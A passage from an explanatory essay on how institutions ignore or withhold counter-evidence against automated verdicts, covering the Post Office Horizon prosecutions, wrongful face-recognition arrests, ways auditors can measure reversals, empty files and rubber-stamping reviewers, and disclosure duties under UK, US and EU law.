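The British Post Office withheld counter-evidence about its computer accounting system, Horizon, from the people it was prosecuting. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran it. Between 2000 and 2013, it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

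The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concludes that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened, and that a number of Post Office employees knew this or should have known. The evidence for these conclusions will come in later volumes. In July, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the other five volumes were still some months away. In mid-November, the inquiry's website still listed only the first as published.

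Much of the evidence about suppressed counter-evidence is in court judgments. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) considered the convictions of 42 people. It relied on an earlier High Court finding of 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had been shown to do so. Fujitsu recorded faults in two sets of logs, which the Post Office had a contractual right to see. As far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office had not disclosed any of these logs in the 42 prosecutions.

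Sub-postmasters who noticed a wrong figure could not dispute it within Horizon. They had to phone a helpline, and the Post Office went on treating the shortfall as an undisputed debt. Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke in a branch, but the Post Office did not consult it in disputes because getting it took time and money. It used management data instead, which the High Court judge found confusing and sometimes wrong.

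Other evidence did not reach the people who needed it. A 2010 note about a bug affecting around 40 branches warned that telling the branches might give them "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, found that a Fujitsu engineer had vouched for Horizon in witness statements without mentioning at least two bugs he knew about. Clarke advised the Post Office to collect all reports of faults in one place. Weeks later, he wrote that he had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes of a call held for that purpose.

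The convictions then became evidence that Horizon was reliable. In January 2012, the Post Office's board was assured that the business had "won every criminal prosecution" that used evidence based on Horizon's integrity. This seems inconsistent with the inquiry's estimate that around 7.5% of those prosecuted were acquitted. Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of Horizon's reliability. If 95% of guilty sub-postmasters and 90% of innocent ones were convicted, because the innocent couldn't see the fault logs, each conviction would provide only about 0.2 decibans of evidence of guilt. Adding up hundreds of convictions would count the same untested assumption hundreds of times.

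The Court of Appeal made a similar point in its summary of *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). It found that the Post Office had in effect required defendants to prove that no loss had occurred, while withholding the material that might have helped them do so. The court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions but upheld the other three because those cases did not depend on Horizon's reliability. The inquiry now puts the number of wrongful convictions at many hundreds, and about 10,000 people are eligible for the compensation schemes.

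### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face recognition to search a large collection of photographs for the faces most similar to a suspect's. Suppose the program wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, and the collection has 10 million faces. A search will then produce about 100 false matches. Even if the program also matches the culprit, a person chosen at random from all the matches has only about a 1% chance of being guilty. The police need other evidence to identify the culprit, and an alibi should count heavily.

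A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, "Arrested by AI", found that 15 police departments in 12 US states had arrested people after such a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of the eight known wrongful arrests it examined, police could have cleared the person beforehand with basic checks of alibis, tattoos, fingerprints or DNA.

Trevis Williams's case, which *The New York Times* reported in August 2025, shows how police can ignore counter-evidence they already have. A woman in Manhattan reported a delivery man for exposing himself. Face recognition software identified Williams as a possible match, and she picked him out of a set of photographs. But he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she described, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the incident. Police held him for more than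 two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The woman's choice of photograph was weaker confirmation than it probably seemed. The program had selected Williams because his face resembled the suspect's, and a witness was likely to notice the same resemblance. Treating the match and the identification as independent would count some of the same evidence twice. His height was better evidence because the program had not used it to choose him.

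In the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, investigators missed counter-evidence because they did not search for it. Local news organisations reported in March 2026 that police had arrested her in July 2025 after face recognition linked her to the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail. Her lawyer then obtained bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Investigators could have requested the same records before arresting her.

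We can't estimate from these cases how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because journalists learn only about the mistakes that somebody exposes, and police departments often don't record how they used a match. The cases do show that police sometimes arrest a person without making ordinary checks that would have produced decisive evidence of innocence.

### What an auditor can measure

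#### Verdicts reversed on appeal

Reversals are useful because somebody outside the agency has looked at the case, but it is easy to calculate a misleading rate from them. Kyrou counts roughly 545 tribunal decisions on averaging, 79% of which went against it. Robodebt affected about 433,000 people, so a manager could also have divided the 431 adverse decisions by 433,000 and reported that 99.9% of the debts had survived.

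Neither figure is the error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others don't know that they can or don't have the time. A low number of appeals doesn't mean there were few errors either. Only two of the 42 people in the Horizon judgment had appealed before the review body referred their cases. A reversal shows that a verdict could not stand, but it doesn't always prove that the accused person was innocent.

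The reasons for the reversals are often more informative than the rate. If reviewers object to the same formula in hundreds of decisions, the agency should test that formula on everyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* recommends that all Australian agencies subject to merits review learn from it. To estimate the error rate, an auditor should draw a random sample that includes cases nobody appealed. If 20% of the verdicts in a sample of 400 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%.

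#### Files with nothing on the other side

An auditor can also count how many files contain at least one contrary item. With the frequencies used in the benefits case, 87 of every 1,000 claimants have a tax match, and 27 of those 87 are honest. Proper searches would find a payslip or an employer's letter for about 20 of the 27 honest people and 9 of the 60 dishonest ones. About a third of the files with a tax match should therefore contain one of these documents.

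If only 2% do, and the frequencies are roughly right, something is almost certainly wrong with the searches or the records. The auditor can't tell from the count whether the program failed to look or found the documents and dropped them, but can find out by repeating the searches for some of the files and comparing the results with the search log. The count also doesn't show that any particular claimant is innocent, because a proper search sometimes finds nothing.

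People may have tampered with the records too. Clarke's account of the destroyed minutes is a reason to compare an agency's files with its suppliers'. An auditor who read only the Post Office's prosecution files would have seen no sign of Fujitsu's fault logs.

#### Reviewers who almost never disagree

A low rate of disagreement can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the program's verdicts, or that the verdicts are good. Let *e* be the share of the program's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct verdicts that reviewers wrongly overrule. Then

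disagreement rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Suppose reviewers disagree with the program 3% of the time and never overrule a correct verdict. The program could be wrong in 3% of cases, with reviewers catching every mistake, or wrong in half of cases, with reviewers catching only 6% of the mistakes.

The agency can separate these possibilities by planting files with verdicts it knows to be wrong. If an official accepts all 20 planted mistakes, the official probably catches fewer than 14% of such mistakes, since anyone who caught more would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all 20. This result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. An official might spot a payslip with the wrong date but miss a fault in the tax database that no document in the file reveals.

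#### Complaints that cannot change the score

The agency should follow some complaints from the moment they arrive, to check whether the program's probability changes when a claimant uploads a payslip through the complaints page. This is the same comparison, with and without one contrary item, that an agency can use to test a language-model judge. If a genuine payslip changes the result when an official enters it but not when a claimant uploads it, the complaints page is disconnected from the judgment.

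That finding proves that the program gives evidence from complaints no weight, whatever its quality. To learn whether the complaints are justified, somebody still has to investigate a sample of them, as the Post Office could have done using Fujitsu's keystroke records.

The agency should also compare complaints with one another. One sub-postmaster's report of an unexplained shortfall is weak evidence of a software fault, since a thief might make the same claim. Similar reports from many unconnected branches are much stronger evidence. A program that judges each file separately will miss this pattern, so the agency needs to record the suspected cause of each complaint and investigate clusters.

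### Legal duties

Section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors in England and Wales to disclose material that might reasonably be considered "capable of undermining the case for the prosecution" or of helping the accused. The Court of Appeal notes that this duty continues after conviction. The Act's code of practice also requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry and to record and keep relevant information. Fault logs for a system whose figures are the main evidence fall within these duties. Clarke told the Post Office that it could not avoid these duties by not keeping minutes.

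The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court, in *State v. Arteaga*, ordered prosecutors to give a defendant information about the face-recognition search that had led to him. For example, if such a search also returned other plausible candidates, the defence can ask whether anyone investigated them.

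These rules apply to criminal cases. An agency that demands a repayment without prosecuting anyone may have weaker duties, although the person can lose thousands of dollars. Australia has since tried to stop a department from hiding adverse rulings. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. As Kyrou explains, its president must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have major implications for policy, and must inform ministers of systemic problems that appear in its cases.

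Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. Such systems include many used by police and those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits or has to repay them. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override its output.

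This rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the requirements for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, now apply from 2 December 2027. The list includes law enforcement (National Law Review). Systems already in use may have longer under transitional rules.

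Even then, Article 14 won't expressly require a program to search for counter-evidence or show it to the reviewer. An agency could give officials a button to override a fraud verdict without showing them the payslip. When face recognition is used for identification, the article will generally require two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. Where the requirement applies, its value will depend on what the two people see, because neither will notice that the suspect is eight inches too tall if both receive only the photographs.
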